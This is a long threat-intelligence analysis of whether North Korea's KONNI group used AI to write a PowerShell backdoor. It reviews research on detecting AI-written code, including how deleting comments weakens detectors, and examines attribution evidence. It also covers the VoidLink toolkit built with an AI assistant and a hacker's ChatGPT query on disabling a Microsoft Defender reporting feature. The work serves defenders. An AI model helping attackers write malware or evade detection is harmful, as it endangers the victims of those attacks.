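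Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* is about a PowerShell script that an attacker used in June to map a company's network. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which the analysts took as a sign that someone had pasted errors back into a chatbot until the code ran. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, and the last used an example name that the attacker had never replaced. Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". That is too strong, since people also share scripts with boastful titles and unused examples. Still, the unchanged server name is better evidence that someone used a template without reading it closely than KONNI's comment is, because KONNI's identifier works.

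IBM was more cautious about Slopoly, although it listed more signs of AI authorship than Check Point Research did for KONNI. Besides the false description and the unused function, its analysts noted extensive comments, logging, careful error handling and accurately named variables. They still called the program only "likely" AI-generated and could not tell which model had produced it. They expect such judgements to become harder, especially for compiled malware, because compiling removes the comments.

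By early 2026, it was at least plausible that an attacker would use an AI model to write a program like KONNI's. Anna Pham of Huntress told IT Brew, in *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026), that generative AI could write scripts effectively but not yet complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust. The threat researcher Selena Larson said on The CyberWire's podcast *AI swarms and cyber alarms* (2026) that she and her colleagues had seen AI used for every kind of script, although the best malware still clearly came from people. These impressions make AI use by KONNI more believable, but they may not be independent of the evidence from the code's comments, because analysts often recognise AI-written scripts by the same kinds of comment. The security company Arctic Wolf, for example, used tutorial-style comments to collect its samples.

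No analyst seems to have publicly challenged Check Point Research's reading of the comments in KONNI's code. The lack of challenges is weak support for that reading, since much of the coverage left the comments out. Anyone testing the claim properly would first have to obtain and decode one of the files.

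## Experiments on recognising AI-generated code

The analysts in these cases judged AI authorship by eye, and they rarely found out whether they were right. In an experiment, researchers know who or what wrote each program, so they can count the mistakes. Most such experiments rely on code stylometry, which uses a program's style to infer who or what wrote it.

### How code stylometry works

Programmers can write the same instruction in many ways, and each programmer tends to keep choosing the same ones. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists the habits that researchers usually measure. These include layout, such as whether lines are indented with tabs or spaces, and naming, such as whether a variable is called "userName" or "user_name". Researchers also measure structure, such as how deeply conditions are nested, and the number, length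 and placement of comments.

Researchers turn these habits into numbers and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The training examples are pieces of code labelled with their true author, and the classifier learns which combinations of habits go with which label. Many newer classifiers are small language models that take the code itself as input and learn patterns from it. Researchers then test the classifier on programs that were not in its training data, because it could have memorised the training examples. Accuracy is the share of these test programs that it labels correctly.

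Stylometry worked on human programmers before it worked on AI. Bisztray and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 92% accuracy across 8,903 programmers. They also cite an experiment in which deliberate edits misled two such classifiers in 99% of attempts, so the method works much better on people who aren't trying to hide their authorship.

### Telling one model from another

Bisztray and colleagues gave eight language models the same 4,000 tasks in the programming language C and collected 32,000 programs. Their best classifier distinguished between programs by two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with 97.56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among five models from different companies, it was 95.40% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

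Comments were the most useful clue. Deleting them lowered the accuracy of one classifier in the five-model test from 92.65% to 85.45%. This supports Check Point Research's decision to look closely at comments, but it also means that much of the evidence is in text that anyone can delete or add without changing what the program does.

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, tested whether classifiers could identify which of 20 models had written a JavaScript program. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of 250 tasks, for a total of 50,000 programs, and the researchers used software to rewrite these into another 200,000 variants. Their best classifier was right 95.8% of the time with five OpenAI models and about 94% with ten models. For all 20, the paper gives an accuracy of 86% in its table of results and 88.5% in its summary.

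Accuracy with five models was still 90% after a tool had shortened the variable names. It was also 90% on programs that the researchers had obfuscated and then partly restored, but dropped to 80% with 20 models. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that the classifiers also pick up deeper patterns, such as how a program passes values from one part to another.

KONNI's obfuscation would be a smaller obstacle than the kinds in this experiment, because decoding it restores the original names and comments.

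However, neither experiment included code written by people. These classifiers can only attribute code to one of the models they were trained to recognise, so they would attribute the backdoor to a model even if a KONNI programmer had written it by hand. They could help to identify which model wrote the backdoor, but only if other evidence had already shown that a model wrote it.

### Telling AI-generated code from human code

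Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) did include human-written code in *AICD Bench*, a set of two million samples in nine programming languages, with AI-generated code from 77 models. In one test, they trained detectors, most of them used in earlier research, on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages, then tried them on other languages and other kinds of program.

The researchers scored the detectors with macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of AI-generated programs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for the human and AI categories, so a detector can't score well by giving everything the same label. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test.

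The detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and familiar kinds of program. The average fell to 0.42 when only the language was new and to 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. The score of 0.20 is far below guessing, which suggests that the patterns the detectors had learned were misleading in the new material.

The mistakes matter for KONNI because the detectors often labelled human-written code as AI-generated. Some human-written programs were misclassified by every detector, but no AI-generated program was. Orel and colleagues inspected these human-written programs by hand and found none of the usual signs of AI, such as wordy comments. They also found that explanatory wording often caused false positives in kinds of code that were absent from the detectors' training data. Check Point Research relies on explanatory wording in a kind of program that was also absent from that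 data.

Better methods improve detection on unfamiliar code. In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition where teams test detectors on the same data, the organisers' baseline scored only 0.305 on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) reports a detector that scored 0.789. Another team reports in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) that its first detector was almost perfect on code like its training data but failed on the competition's test. A third of the test samples mixed code with ordinary text, and the training data had no such samples.

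### Removing the comments or mixing the authors

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The detector had to recognise files in which an AI had written or changed any part. When set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human-written files, it caught 47.1% of the files with AI involvement, but only 21.4% after the researchers removed the comments.

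The detector did far worse on mixed files than on files written entirely by AI. Its macro F1 was between 0.87 and 0.89 when a model had written the whole file, 0.50 when a model had completed a file that a person had begun, and 0.45 when a model had filled gaps in the middle. Labelling every file human would have scored about 0.39 on the two mixed-file tests.

Other detectors often mistook code written partly by a person and partly by AI for fully AI-generated code. The best classifier that Orel and colleagues tried labelled 58% of these mixed samples as fully AI-generated and recognised only 39% as mixed. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that its system made this mistake more often than any other. So even if a detector flagged KONNI's backdoor as AI-generated, a person might have written part of it.

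In most of these mixed samples, a model had completed or rewritten a person's code. KONNI's programmers may instead have reworked a model's code, a case Xu and colleagues did not test. Most of the model's style would presumably survive changes to a few lines, but extensive rewriting might leave very little of it.

Xu and colleagues also tested their detector for false alarms on 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of these files, but the rate varied between programming languages and was about ten times the overall figure for the worst one. Xu and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the detector's performance in practice.

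### AI-generated PowerShell malware

The C, JavaScript and *AICD Bench* experiments did not cover PowerShell, the language of KONNI's backdoor. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, by Pianese and colleagues, covered PowerShell but compared what programs do, without testing whether anyone could recognise their author.

The researchers collected 1,944 real samples of malicious PowerShell (817 scripts and 1,127 one-line commands). For 236 of these, they had four language models write programs meant to do the same thing. They ran each real sample and its AI-generated counterparts in a sandbox with the security tools switched off, and recorded which detection rules each one triggered. Each rule describes a suspicious action, such as bypassing Windows' approval prompts. The comparison covers the 212 cases in which the real sample triggered at least one rule.

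They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules that both programs trigger divided by the number that at least one of them triggers. Suppose a real script triggers rules for creating a scheduled task, changing an antivirus setting, downloading a file and deleting a file. The AI-generated version triggers the first three and one for reading saved passwords. The scripts share three of the five rules, so the index is 60%. It is 100% if they trigger the same rules and zero if they share none.

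The best of the four models had a median index of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its programs matched the real sample completely. For the other three, between 31% and 47% of programs did. The wording still often differed.

These figures probably overstate how well the models reproduced whole scripts. Judging by the sampling method, about half the test samples were one-line commands, which give a model few chances to make mistakes. The rules are also broad, so two programs can trigger the same rules and still differ in detail.

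Even so, the results suggest that the behaviour of a malicious PowerShell program reveals little about whether a person or a model wrote it.

The experiment also roughly tests whether tidy code points to AI. Pianese and colleagues ran a Microsoft tool that checks PowerShell code for departures from good practice. It found no faults in 44.0% of the best model's programs and in 38.9% of the real malware. A difference this small would hardly help to tell whether AI wrote a particular script, though the tool doesn't measure everything Check Point Research meant by clean structure.

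### What a positive result would mean

Suppose a test flags 95% of AI-generated scripts and 5% of human-written ones. The chance that a flagged script is AI-generated depends on both these rates and how common AI-generated scripts are, so it may not be 95%. The table applies the test to 10,000 scripts, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Share of all scripts that are AI-generated | AI-generated scripts flagged | Human-written scripts flagged | Chance that a flagged script is AI-generated |
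|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 80% | 7,600 | 100 | 99% |

In the top row, only 500 of the scripts are AI-generated, and the test flags 475 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 human-written scripts, which is another 475, so only half of the flagged scripts are AI-generated. The test is equally accurate in all three rows.

The KONNI case depends on what share of new malicious PowerShell scripts was AI-generated in late 2025, which none of these experiments measures. Someone who thinks AI-generated malware was already common by then can reasonably find the same evidence that AI wrote the backdoor more convincing than someone who thinks it was rare.

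A low false-alarm rate can matter more than catching every case. Xu and colleagues' detector misses more than half of the files with AI involvement, but it flags only about 1% of human-written ones. If 5% of files had AI involvement, a flagged file would have a 71% chance of being one of them, compared with 50% for the invented test. For code without comments, the figure would drop to 53%.

### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over to KONNI's script

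The headline accuracies are averages over thousands of programs that resemble the training data. KONNI's backdoor is a single script that somebody may have edited, and most of these detectors were not trained on its language or on that kind of program. The experiments show that each of these differences can lower accuracy, but they don't measure the combined effect.

Not knowing who or what wrote the script also makes detection harder. Nobody outside the group knows which model KONNI used, if any, and detectors can fail on models that were not in their training data. Studies of AI-written prose have repeatedly found this, according to *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026). If a person wrote the script, a classifier would ideally have samples of that person's earlier work, which might also contain many neat comments.

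A classifier may not need a long script to recognise AI-generated code. The best classifier in the C experiment used only the first 512 tokens (words or fragments of code) of each program and beat others that used four times as many. But those programs were unedited and came from models it had been trained to recognise. In a short script, a single pasted comment can also make up a large part of the evidence.

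Check Point Research does not report running a stylometric test on KONNI's code or counting how often its three markers appear in scripts whose authors are known.

Without much difficulty, researchers could count how many malicious PowerShell scripts from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, contain a comment addressed to "you" beside a value to fill in, and compare that with a set of AI-generated scripts. Some of the human-written scripts could come from the 817 real ones that Pianese and colleagues collected, once the recent ones were removed. KONNI's own older scripts would be more useful, because they would show whether the group's programmers wrote such comments before they could have asked a chatbot.

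## Comparison with earlier attacks: who was responsible and who was targeted

Check Point Research examined KONNI's older scripts to identify the attackers, not to determine who or what wrote the backdoor. It compared how the malware installs itself with the methods used in attacks that other researchers had already linked to the group. It made almost no use of the backdoor, the newest part of the attack, in this comparison.

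### The evidence for KONNI

Check Point gives four reasons for attributing the attack to KONNI. The shortcut file's structure and execution closely match those of shortcuts that earlier reports attributed to the group. One lure has the same name, Avinash_CV.lnk, as a file in an earlier report on KONNI. Like KONNI's earlier attacks, this one runs through several small scripts that each do one job. The October 2025 version also reuses script names and code from older KONNI attacks, including a script named start.vbs that launches a batch file named simi.bat. The report shows a start.vbs from December 2024 beside the October 2025 one.

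The script comparison supports the attribution of the later samples only indirectly, because start.vbs belongs to the October version. The evidence linking the October version to the later samples is good. Both use the same small program to gain administrator rights and the same arithmetic obfuscation, and the later batch file still tries to start a program that only the October version included. An outsider would have little reason to copy a command that fails. The link from October 2025 back to December 2024 is weaker, since the published comparison covers only one script. The argument also depends on the original attribution of the December 2024 attack to KONNI being correct.

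The shortcut's structure connects the later samples to KONNI more directly. But the researchers don't list the matching features, so other analysts would have to repeat the comparison to judge how unusual those features are.

### One file or two named Avinash_CV.lnk

The security company Group-IB has published a sandbox test of a file named avinash_cv.lnk. The file's hash matches the last of the seven shortcut-file hashes on Check Point Research's list, so both companies had the same file. The creation, modification and access times stored in the file are all 12 December 2024 at 09:35:09.

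Two different files with the same unusual name would suggest that the same people made both. But the earlier KONNI report may have been about this very file, in which case the matching name is to be expected. The file's value as evidence then depends on why Check Point Research counts it as part of the campaign, which the researchers don't explain. If it installs the same backdoor with the same project identifier, it is strong evidence of a link to KONNI, because a file that others had already attributed to the group would contain the campaign's main tool. If the researchers included it only because of the earlier attribution, it adds no evidence.

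If the dates are right, someone made this shortcut ten months before the October samples appeared and 13 months before the report. Either the campaign had been running for much longer than the October samples suggest, or the list includes a file from an older campaign. The sandbox test slightly supports an early date because it recorded a command containing a web address. That would fit a version that downloads its tools during installation, like the October version but unlike the later ones, but a command can contain a web address for other reasons.

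The older start.vbs also dates from December 2024, but it may come from the same attack as the shortcut, and the researchers may even have dated the script from the shortcut. If the script and the shortcut do come from the same attack, the matching filename and the matching script would both go back to one earlier incident and would not be two separate reasons for naming KONNI.

The dates inside a shortcut may not show when it was made. Windows copies them from the file that the shortcut points to, the attacker's clock may be wrong, and simple tools can write any date. An attacker can also reuse one shortcut as a template for months, changing its contents but not its dates. Three times that match to the second suggest that a tool wrote them, or that the shortcut pointed to a file created at that moment. The date of the first upload to VirusTotal would be more reliable, since a file must exist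 before anyone can upload it, but neither company gives that date.

### Could someone else have left the same evidence?

North Korean groups attack in similar ways, so files that resemble KONNI's may also resemble another group's. When the Chinese security company QiAnXin analyzed shortcut files from late 2023, it first suspected APT37, another North Korean group, because of the files' size and the way they ran code. It attributed them to KONNI after reading the script they installed and the messages the script exchanged with its server.

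The same analysts found that KONNI and a third North Korean group, Kimsuky, had scrambled their hidden files with the same XOR key, 119. Two groups choosing independently from 255 useful keys would rarely pick the same one, so this suggests shared or copied code. Like KONNI, Kimsuky also uses small scripts with separate jobs. SOC Prime's *Malicious LNK Files Distributing a Python-Based Backdoor and Changes in Distribution Techniques* (2026) describes Kimsuky attacks that start with a shortcut file and go through PowerShell, scheduled tasks, VBScript and batch files to a backdoor.

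According to QiAnXin, the best clues to the group's identity were the obfuscation, the details of the script code and the format of the messages to the server. Check Point Research compares script code, but it doesn't report any older KONNI malware with the new backdoor's obfuscation or message format. It also doesn't report that the campaign shared a server with earlier KONNI attacks.

Careful analysts can still tell the groups' shortcut files apart. According to Genians, a South Korean security company that has followed KONNI for years, a December 2025 study by the country's Financial Security Institute compared shortcut files from KONNI, Kimsuky and APT37 and found small differences in how they are built and in what they do and in which order. Check Point's researchers may have relied on such differences when they called the match close.

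Imitation is another possibility, because KONNI's scripts are easy to get. The table of contents of a July 2023 report by Genians (2023) lists a script named start.vbs and five batch files. The blogger muff-in later analyzed a sample from April 2025 with much the same design: a shortcut containing a harmless PDF and a compressed package, and a start.vbs that launches a batch file. Anyone could copy the scripts from the blog post, which prints them in full, or from the sample itself.

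In both of these older cases, the batch files were named with eight-digit numbers. "Start" is a generic name for a first script, so simi.bat is the better clue, if it does appear in older KONNI attacks. Check Point Research implies that it does but doesn't identify the attack.

A criminal with no wish to deceive anyone seems to have had little reason to copy KONNI's scripts, even though they work. Copying them would have provided only a few lines of installation code that any competent programmer could replace, and the criminal would still have had to write or obtain a new backdoor.

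Someone trying to frame KONNI would probably have imitated the group more closely. Blockchain lures and an unfamiliar backdoor are departures from the group's habits, whereas a document about Korean politics would have fit them. An impostor could also easily have used North Korean expressions to suggest a North Korean author. Genians' *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices* (2025) describes an earlier KONNI attack in which the attackers posed as a police investigator and used such expressions, including "incha" for "soon". Check Point Research reports no such language in the blockchain campaign.

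A more serious possibility is that another North Korean group used the same scripts and was behind the blockchain lures. In that case, the lures would not be evidence that KONNI had changed its targets. Check Point Research itself says that other North Korean groups are better known for targeting cryptocurrency. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what may be one of them, a group tracked as UNK_DeadDrop that also targeted developers and that analysts consider likely to be North Korean.

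KONNI remains the most likely culprit, since nobody has published evidence for a specific alternative. The evidence that a North Korean group was responsible is stronger than the evidence that the group was KONNI.

### A group with many names

KONNI began as the name of a program. According to QiAnXin, the security team Cisco Talos described the program in 2017, and the South Korean company ESTsecurity wrote about a suspected group of the same name in 2019. The shared name still causes confusion, because a report that mentions "Konni" may mean the program or the group.

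Security companies also give their own names to the groups they follow. Microsoft called KONNI Osmium and later renamed it Opal Sleet. Proofpoint calls it TA406, and Trend Micro calls it Earth Imp. Broadcom's name is Vedalia, according to GBHackers' *Vedalia APT Group Exploits Oversized LNK Files to Deliver Malware*. Each company sees different attacks and decides for itself which ones belong together, so two names may cover mostly the same activity but not include all the same attacks. News articles usually list the names as aliases, which implies that they cover exactly the same activity.

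The larger disagreement is over how KONNI is related to Kimsuky and APT37. MSMT treats KONNI and Kimsuky as separate groups within the 63 Research Center of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. It places APT37 in the Ministry of State Security, the country's secret police.

Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, associates KONNI with APT37 in its *Opal Sleet* entry. Check Point Research's *Chain Reaction*, from 2023, listed the Konni program among tools attributed to APT37, but Check Point's January 2026 report treats KONNI as a group in its own right.

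Genians notes that all three groups overlap in their targets and servers, so some researchers count them as one. Clifford and colleagues mention another view, that Kimsuky is a very large group and TA406 is one of its branches. They add that North Korea keeps reorganising and renaming its intelligence agencies, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who did what. For example, the Ministry of State Security became the National Intelligence Agency in June 2026.

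These accounts partly disagree because they describe different things. Security companies group attacks by files and servers, which attackers can share with colleagues or copy from rivals. MSMT describes who reports to whom, partly from intelligence that its member governments have not published. MSMT is probably the better source on whether KONNI is a separate unit, although readers can't check its evidence and the reporting lines may have changed since October 2025. If its account is right, shared tools between KONNI and Kimsuky are unsurprising, and Check Point Research would still have named the right research centre even if it confused the two.

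### What else KONNI was doing at the time

Genians reported three other KONNI operations between November 2025 and March 2026. All three used lures aimed at South Koreans, and the known victims include people who work with North Korean defectors.

| Operation | Lures | How the files reached people | Main malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain campaign | Blockchain project documents | A Discord link; how people received it is unknown | A new PowerShell backdoor and SimpleHelp |
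| Find Hub phone wipes | Tax notices, then a "stress relief" program | Email, then victims' KakaoTalk accounts | EndRAT, RemcosRAT, QuasarRAT and RftRAT |
| Operation Poseidon | Bank notices and invitations to lecture on human rights | Email, with links that passed through advertising services | EndRAT |
| KakaoTalk campaign | An appointment as a human rights lecturer, then a video proposal | Email, then victims' KakaoTalk accounts | EndRAT, RftRAT and RemcosRAT |

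The most unusual of these attacks wiped victims' phones through Find Hub, Google's service for locating and remotely erasing lost Android devices. According to Genians, the attackers first infected victims' computers and monitored them for a long time, which let them obtain the victims' Google passwords. They then used Find Hub to check that a victim was away from home and to erase the victim's phone and tablet. Because the phone had been erased, the victim saw no notifications while the attackers sent malware to the victim's contacts through KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, on the victim's computer. In September 2025 they sent malware to a young North Korean defector from the account of a counsellor who supports defector students.

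Operation Poseidon came to light on 19 January 2026, according to New Kerala's *N. Korea-linked hackers exploit Naver, Google ads to spread malware* (2026), three days before Check Point Research published its report. Advertising companies count clicks by sending people through the advertising company's address before the advertiser's page opens. Genians found that the attackers put the address of a harmful file into such links, so email filters treated them as links to a trusted Google address. The attackers stored the files on poorly protected WordPress sites they had broken into.

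Asia Business Daily's *Preparing a North Korea Documentary, Please Review* (2026) dates the report on the KakaoTalk campaign to 16 March 2026. According to Genians, the attackers stayed hidden on a victim's computer, stole documents and then sent a file about a supposed North Korea video to selected friends on the victim's KakaoTalk list, this time without needing to wipe a phone.

News coverage has made these operations easy to confuse. The Hacker News covered the phone wipes and Operation Poseidon in the same article as the blockchain campaign. The article treats them as separate, but the combined coverage may be why ThaiCERT wrote that the attack on developers begins with phishing emails. The emails in the article belong to Operation Poseidon. There is no published evidence that the blockchain campaign wiped phones, used advertising links or spread through KakaoTalk.

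The evidence connecting the three South Korean operations is also stronger than the evidence connecting the blockchain campaign to any of them. Genians' reports on all three describe code containing the name of a folder on the attackers' computer, "3_Attack Weapon", which the attackers had forgotten to remove. A server in Japan also links the KakaoTalk campaign to earlier KONNI attacks. None of the 11 domains and IP addresses that Check Point Research published appears in Genians' lists for the phone wipes and the KakaoTalk campaign.

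The lack of a shared server is only weak evidence that KONNI was not responsible, because the group often changes servers and has little reason to reuse a free web-hosting account. Still, the attribution of the blockchain campaign lacks one of the usual kinds of evidence.

If KONNI was responsible, it carried out these attacks in addition to its usual work. Check Point Research calls the choice of blockchain developers "a notable shift in behavior", but the group also attacked people concerned with North Korea before, during and after the period in which the blockchain samples appeared.

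### Who the lures were written for

The case that the attackers were targeting blockchain developers depends on the project proposals that Check Point Research found, some of which included a budget and delivery milestones. Such a file would interest few people, but a software engineer expecting a new project or the manager of a development team might well open it.

The documents would also suit other readers. Clients send contractors budgets with milestones when asking for bids, so the attackers may have been looking for freelancers or small software agencies. Investors and business partners also read project plans. Many of these people would have no access to a wallet or a company's source code, so infecting their computers might have given the attackers very little.

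In the body of its report, Check Point writes that the campaign "appears to target" engineering teams and that the lures are "often" about blockchain. In the list of findings at the top, it writes that the campaign "targets" developers. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, because the lures show whom the attackers hoped to interest but not who received them.

Avinash_CV.lnk doesn't fit the description. Its name suggests a job application from someone with an Indian first name, which a recruiter or manager would probably read. It could still be part of an attempt to get into software companies, since they hire many Indian engineers. It may also belong to a different operation, as its dates suggest.

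### Where the uploads came from

The evidence that the campaign reached new countries is weaker. Check Point found that people "associated with" Japan, Australia and India had uploaded several of the samples to VirusTotal, but it doesn't say how many samples came from each country.

VirusTotal can record where an upload seems to come from, which is often not where the attack happened. A company in Singapore may send suspicious files to a security team in Australia, which then uploads them. Some security products upload files automatically from a data centre, and people may upload through a connection in another country. Researchers also trade samples and upload them again, so a file received in Seoul can reach VirusTotal from Tokyo. Attackers sometimes upload their own malware to check whether scanners recognise it.

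Upload data can also miss victims. People who don't notice an infection upload nothing, and companies with confidential documents often avoid public scanning services because other users can download the files. A country with many infected developers could therefore be missing from the data.

As with AI authorship, the claim about targeting was stronger in the report's summary than in its body, and stronger still in the press. In the body, Check Point saw the uploads as pointing to "a potential geographic expansion". Its key findings, at the top of the report, describe the activity as "indicating broader targeting" in the region, including the three countries. The Hacker News then wrote that the campaign "has targeted Japan, Australia, and India".

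The three countries are still a reasonable lead on where the targets were. Several uploads from places where KONNI rarely appears are more suggestive than one, and an Indian name on a CV would fit a target in India. Reports from companies in those countries, or telemetry from their computers, could confirm this.

It is also unclear what KONNI would be expanding from, because Check Point Research and MSMT disagree about whether its usual targets are South Korean or Russian. Japan, Australia and India might be new targets on either account, but the group has worked outside South Korea before.

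### KONNI's earlier interest in money

Check Point Research mentions that KONNI had previously shown signs of seeking money and cryptocurrency, but gives no details. MSMT supports this in its October 2025 report, which says the group began for-profit operations at least five years earlier.

The first-half 2023 report from Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, lists a KONNI campaign from April and May. The attackers sent shortcut files with tax-related documents to Korean-language businesses, and Trend Micro thought the campaign was "possibly motivated by monetary goals". Tax notices are weak evidence of a financial motive, because nearly every business will open one and the attackers behind the phone wipes also used them to target people who help defectors.

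S2W's *Analysis of the KONNI's LINKON Malware* (2025) describes a closer precedent, a shortcut file that the South Korean security company found on 23 January 2025. The attackers had disguised the file as a presentation from South Korea's Financial Intelligence Unit, which works against money laundering. Its subject was plans to inspect "virtual asset" businesses, the South Korean legal term for firms such as cryptocurrency exchanges. The file referred to a meeting held on 20 December 2024, so S2W presumes that the attackers used it against such businesses after that date. S2W adds that KONNI had repeatedly used documents on this theme.

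The shortcut also installed its tools in a familiar way, by opening a harmless document, unpacking scripts from inside itself and using Windows' scheduled tasks to keep them running. So KONNI seems to have been sending cryptocurrency businesses the same general kind of file about a year before Check Point Research published its report.

Like Check Point Research, S2W inferred the targets from the subject of the lure. Neither company reports a theft, and a spy might also want an exchange's files, for instance to learn how it traces stolen funds. MSMT's statement is better evidence that the group has worked for money because it doesn't depend on the lures, but it doesn't show what the attackers wanted in these two campaigns.

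The financial aim, if there was one, was therefore not new. KONNI's targets were new for the group, because this campaign went after developers who build blockchain products, while the 2025 lure would have interested managers and compliance staff at cryptocurrency businesses. Other attackers had already targeted blockchain developers.

North Korea's thefts have grown since MSMT counted at least $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The head of the exchange Bitget said North Korean hackers were probably behind the theft of $351.6 million in September 2026, according to *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026). The security news site The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that hackers had taken about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in late October and that the FBI blamed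 TraderTraitor. MSMT places this North Korean group in a different research institute from KONNI.

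## More direct evidence of attackers using AI: files, servers and accounts

Analysts sometimes have more direct evidence of AI authorship than the style of the code. Attackers sometimes leave their instructions for the model on an open server, and an AI company can sometimes read what its users asked for. The best documented case is VoidLink, a Linux toolkit that Check Point Research described two days before it published the KONNI report.

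### VoidLink's leaked files

The researchers found evidence of AI use in a directory that VoidLink's developer had left open on a server. It contained source code, plans and test results, along with files that TRAE, a programming tool with a built-in AI assistant, creates automatically. Before finding the directory, the researchers had thought that VoidLink, which was mature and efficiently designed, was a large project by an advanced group.

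The TRAE files preserved part of what the developer had told the assistant, in Chinese. The researchers did not get the full conversation, but the developer had probably supplied a small existing codebase and had first asked for a plan. The plan assigned the work to three teams, each with its own programming language, and split it into sprints, which are short blocks of work with fixed goals. The earliest document, dated 27 November 2025, laid out 20 weeks of work, and the schedules together covered more than 30 weeks.

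The teams seem to have existed only in the plans. A test report dated 4 December, one week after the first plan, describes a working toolkit of more than 88,000 lines. That is over 12,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand. The December date has some outside support, because someone had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal by then. The researchers had also watched the toolkit grow much faster than planned. The start date is less certain because it comes from the developer's own files. Some of the lines could also have come from the existing code, although the researchers think the developer had all of it rewritten.

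The researchers then compared the source code with the leaked plans, which included rules for how the code should look, down to the header at the top of each file. The code followed these rules so closely that the researchers had little doubt its style came from them. But a human programmer could also have followed the rules, so the match alone doesn't show who wrote the code.

Finally, they repeated the process by giving the leaked documents to a model in the same programming tool and having it carry out the plan one sprint at a time. Its code came to resemble VoidLink's in structure and content. The resemblance is limited evidence that a model wrote VoidLink, because the documents are so detailed that anyone who followed them would produce something similar. The test does show that a model could do the work quickly.

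The case for AI authorship is strong because these findings support one another. The developer used an AI assistant on this project, the dates leave too little time to write the code by hand, and the code matches the plan. None of this depends on comments in the malware. The claim that VoidLink had only one developer is less certain. Check Point Research called it likely in January, but its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, published at the end of March, presents it as fact.

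### Why finished malware can hide the use of AI

The March digest draws a lesson from VoidLink that is in tension with the KONNI report. According to the digest, nobody could see AI's part in the toolkit until an unrelated security mistake exposed it, and analysts should assume AI involvement by default, even in malware that shows no sign of it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) likewise describes AI's involvement as "often invisible in the finished artifact".

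The two cases also show that tidy code can suggest either a professional team or AI. Before the leak, VoidLink's orderly engineering looked like the work of professionals, and without the leaked files, the researchers might still believe that a team wrote it. In KONNI's backdoor, Check Point Research counted orderly sections as a sign of AI, though not sufficient evidence on their own.

The difference is partly technical, because the copy of VoidLink on VirusTotal was compiled, which removes comments, while KONNI's backdoor is a script. Equally careful attackers will usually leave fewer traces of a model in a compiled program than in a script.

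Even among scripts, the visible cases may be few and unrepresentative. Suppose a model wrote half of all new malicious scripts, but only one in ten of those still has a telltale comment, and no human-written script has one. Analysts relying on such comments would find AI in only 5% of scripts. For a script without one, the chance of AI authorship would fall only from 50% to about 47%. The absence of such comments is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

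The attackers who leave markers are probably the careless ones. According to the March digest, most people on criminal forums ask a model for malware as they would type a query into a search engine. Experts who work methodically leave far fewer traces. A careless user may have left in KONNI's comment about the project identifier, and VoidLink's developer was also careless, in that case with a server.

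Assuming AI involvement by default is sensible when planning defences, but it can't help decide whether AI was used in a particular case, because the assumption applies equally to every new piece of malware. It also makes it harder to see why the KONNI report is news, since a sign of AI in one more backdoor is not much of a surprise if AI involvement is already expected.

### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

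The clearest view of AI use by North Korean hackers comes from an August 2026 Genians study of servers used by Kimsuky, a group that MSMT places in the same research centre as KONNI. Genians spent months analysing logs from the group's command servers and found that the hackers also used the servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI.

The logs contain traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run language models on the user's own computer. An installer shows only that someone downloaded a program, but the Ollama traces include a pair of key files that it creates when it first starts, so someone must have run it at least once. The GPT4All traces include a database that the program creates when a user sets up its document search. This feature finds passages relevant to a question in a chosen collection of documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer.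 Genians points out that a hacking group could search stolen documents this way, but it doesn't say which documents Kimsuky had connected.

The table separates what the hackers had on the servers from what Genians could connect to attacks.

| What Genians found | What it shows | Connection to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, GPT4All and Msty | The hackers installed all three, started Ollama and set up document search in GPT4All | None shown |
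| Software components for building AI agents, and speech recognition tools | The hackers collected them and saved Korean-language tutorials | No finished tool found |
| Cursor, an AI programming tool | Someone edited a document in it and used it to view data from a malware test | Preparation for a campaign, but no malware code traced to Cursor's AI |
| A question to ChatGPT | Someone asked how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender | Use of the answer unknown |
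| Lure documents | An automated process probably produced them | The hackers sent them to targets |

Cursor comes closest to the KONNI case, because a hacker could use it to write a backdoor. The hackers had it open while checking that their malware could upload information from an infected computer, and the test data match what the group's real scripts collect. But Cursor is an ordinary text editor that people can use without its AI. The logs show that a malware developer had an AI programming tool open, which is more than anyone has shown for KONNI, but they don't show that the AI wrote any malware.

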